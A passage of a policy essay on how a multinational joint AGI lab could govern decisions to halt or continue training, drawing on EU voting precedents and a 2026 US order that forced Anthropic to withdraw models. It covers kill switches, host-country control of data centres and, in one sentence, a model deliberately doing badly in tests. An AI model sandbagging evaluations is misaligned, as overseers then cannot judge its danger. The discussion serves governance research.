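The power to refuse the renewal matters as much as its date. If the lab treated the renewal as an ordinary decision, the United States could renew the permission with its own votes. If it counted as a major decision, any four founders could end the run by withholding their consent, so the single founder in the example would still need three allies.

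A 20-day permission would have to be renewed four times during the run, and a group of four could demand something in return each time. The baseline rules that Aarne and Petrie discuss would protect other uses of the chips, but a refusal to renew would still stop the training, so the group would keep its leverage over the lab.

The people running the lab might also find reasons to keep training. When the Council failed to set cereal prices in 1985, the Commission used its own powers to manage the markets because the new season could not be delayed. An operator losing more than $20 million a day would face a similar temptation.

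Safety cases create another problem. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make watertight safety cases for them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A cautious government might welcome that, but one that had joined to build AGI quickly might see a standard nobody can yet meet as a permanent veto.

### Leaving would not make the objector safer

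The EU often deals with a determined objector by going ahead without it. Sweden kept its own divorce rules, and a unitary patent has no effect in Spain. This works because most laws apply within a territory.

An accident with advanced AI might not stay within one country. If New Zealand left the lab and eight founders continued a dangerous training run, New Zealanders could be harmed as easily as anyone else. Their government would also have given up its vote, its access to the kill switches and perhaps its part of the encrypted weights. It would be better off staying in the lab and being outvoted.

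Leaving makes more sense for a government that only objects to taking part, for example because it does not want its money to support military uses of AI. Something like constructive abstention could also suit it. Forethought proposes that the project offer non-members cheap but restricted access to its AI, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, as long as they stop training frontier models. These benefits address the fear of exclusion and, if the members keep their promise, the fear of domination, but they would do nothing to prevent an accident.

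A few founders could seriously harm the lab by leaving. The Netherlands and South Korea would have leverage from their role in chipmaking that New Zealand lacks, much as Hungary and Slovakia could hold up the Ukraine loan from outside. Forethought also mentions the threat of building a rival "Airbus for AGI". If a government objected on safety grounds, a second project racing the first could make matters worse.

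### Fewer matters to trade

EU governments settle hundreds of different questions together, and a government that gives way on fisheries may want help on transport a month later. Governments in a joint lab would have far fewer decisions to trade. On the most important one, whether to continue training, the same cautious governments might face the same eager ones every time.

The voting shares in Forethought's lab would weaken restraint further. Governments in the Council hold back partly because they may lose the next vote, but the United States could never lose an ordinary vote in the lab. It might want its allies' goodwill, but it would not need them to hold back in return.

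The Community had only six members in 1966 and still developed a very strong habit of avoiding votes, so a small membership is not the main obstacle. But those six were building a common market, and each had its own farmers, budget and trade interests to protect in later negotiations.

The founders of a lab could widen the bargaining to include the location of data centres, research contracts or access to finished models. Simulations by König and Junge suggest that linking even a few decisions can create much more agreement. Such trades would help with disputes about money. Paying German farmers to accept a lower cereal price, for example, compensates the people who lose from it. But trades would be a poor way to settle a dispute about danger, because if Canada dropped a safety objection in return for a data centre, the training run would be no safer.

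The members could also bring outside matters such as trade or defence into the bargaining. That would give them more to exchange, but a member could then use its right to halt training as leverage in an unrelated dispute, as Britain used its vetoes during the beef crisis.

### The host can act alone

The refugee scheme of 2015 failed partly because the EU had to rely on national officials to carry it out. A joint lab would likewise rely on the countries that host its computers. If the members voted for a halt, a host country could post guards at the data centre and tell the operators to continue.

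Forethought's kill switches are supposed to prevent this, but they may conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends cutting the data centres off from outside networks, which would rule out a remote shutdown device. A foreign leader would then need someone inside the project to carry out a shutdown order, as the President does in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, and the host could refuse that person entry.

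The host could also impose a halt that the other members did not want. The United States showed how quickly a government can act when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An unnamed source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said officials called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to comply. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

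The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., less than four and a half hours after the reported call. It barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department probably used a kind of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. He describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

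The government partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the abrupt withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

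The order stopped people from using finished models but did not stop the training of new ones. Chatham House notes that restricting a model just before its release does not slow development at the frontier. The episode is good evidence of how fast a host government can act against a company on its territory, but weaker evidence that it could stop training as easily. A training run may be easier to stop in one respect, because it happens at a few known sites.

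The order's focus on nationality would be especially awkward for a joint lab, since it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar order to a lab in the United States could shut out scientists from the other eight founders while American staff kept working. Under Forethought's plan, the other founders might be able to unlock a stored model and continue at their own sites, unless the order also bound the American company doing the work.

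Allied governments had no formal say in the June decision. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for Mythos and, according to Chatham House, lost it only days after Anthropic made its offer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the order cut allied governments off from a model important to their security. The United States has since drawn up a framework for reviewing advanced models before their release, but had not published it as of October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists, among other unknowns, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

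A treaty could require the host to consult the other members before stopping a run. That might prevent a careless decision, but a government that believes it faces an urgent security threat will probably stop the run before consulting them.

### Four features worth adapting

**Stated reasons.** The EU's foreign policy brake requires a government to explain its objection. A lab could require an objector to describe the evidence, the danger and the change that would let training resume. This would help the lab know what to fix. After the June order, Anthropic was left guessing because, it complained, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

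In the same dispute, reasons given later did not produce agreement. Officials believed that another company had found a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein still described the facts as murky. A lab would need independent experts to judge such claims, and even they might disagree, because a model can deliberately do badly in tests. The halt might also come too late if a government had to prove its case before the computers stopped, so it would be safer to stop first and require the reasons within hours.

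Referring a decision to heads of government would partly make up for the small number of subjects on which the lab itself decides, because leaders also deal with trade, defence and much else and can offer concessions that a lab's board cannot. It would also make one government answer to its closest allies for a costly halt.

But national leaders know less about the model than the lab's staff, and they may bring in other quarrels. When the United States acted against Anthropic, the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Requiring the leaders to reach a consensus, as the EU's do, could also defeat the purpose of the referral. The United States alone could restart a run if consensus were needed to keep it stopped, and New Zealand alone could stop it permanently if consensus were needed to resume. Requiring six of the nine countries to agree to resume would avoid both results, though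 the country with the computers might still ignore the decision.

The emergency brakes at least set a fixed deadline for the leaders, but it is four months, and a lab would need one measured in days. At $21.7 million a day, a one-week halt would cost about $150 million and a 30-day halt about $650 million, compared with $2.6 billion for four months.

Washington could adopt a similar limit for its own orders. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that emergency orders against a widely used model should expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The government would also have to send committees of Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it, but it would have prevented an open-ended shutdown.

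Any deadline on a halt favours the side that gets its way when the deadline passes. If a halt at the lab expired automatically, the United States could wait 30 days and resume the run without answering the objection. If the halt continued automatically, the objectors would have no reason to negotiate. Requiring new evidence for an extension is a reasonable compromise, but researchers may need more than a month to find out why a model behaves strangely.

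The Ioannina mechanism is the easiest device to translate into numbers, and it would set a low threshold for discussion. Under Forethought's plan, any four of the nine founders can block a major decision. The EU currently lets 55% of a blocking minority demand further talks. Since 55% of four is 2.2, three founders could do so.

The Ioannina mechanism would do less in such a small group. In the EU, eight states can invoke it, although a block takes 13. In the lab, it would help only a group of three founders, one short of a blocking minority. The EU's earlier threshold of 75% would also require three founders, while in the Council the change from 75% to 55% lowered the number from ten states to eight. To let two founders force a discussion, the lab would have to set its threshold at half of a blocking minority or less.

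A second threshold based on voting shares would hardly help the allies. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, so a second threshold set at 55% of that would be about 18%. If every share in the project carried votes, the eight founders other than the United States would together have only 15%.

Forethought also leaves training off its list of major decisions, so the lab would have to extend the trigger to cover it. Even then, the right to a discussion would achieve little if training continued in the meantime, and the majority could end the group's claim by meeting the demands of one of its three members. Britain and Italy lost Sweden's support this way in 1995.

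A three-day pause during the talks would cost about $65 million and give the three founders more influence. They could also ask for another pause the following week. The lab could limit them to one request for each stage of training, but they might save it for later and not act on an early warning.
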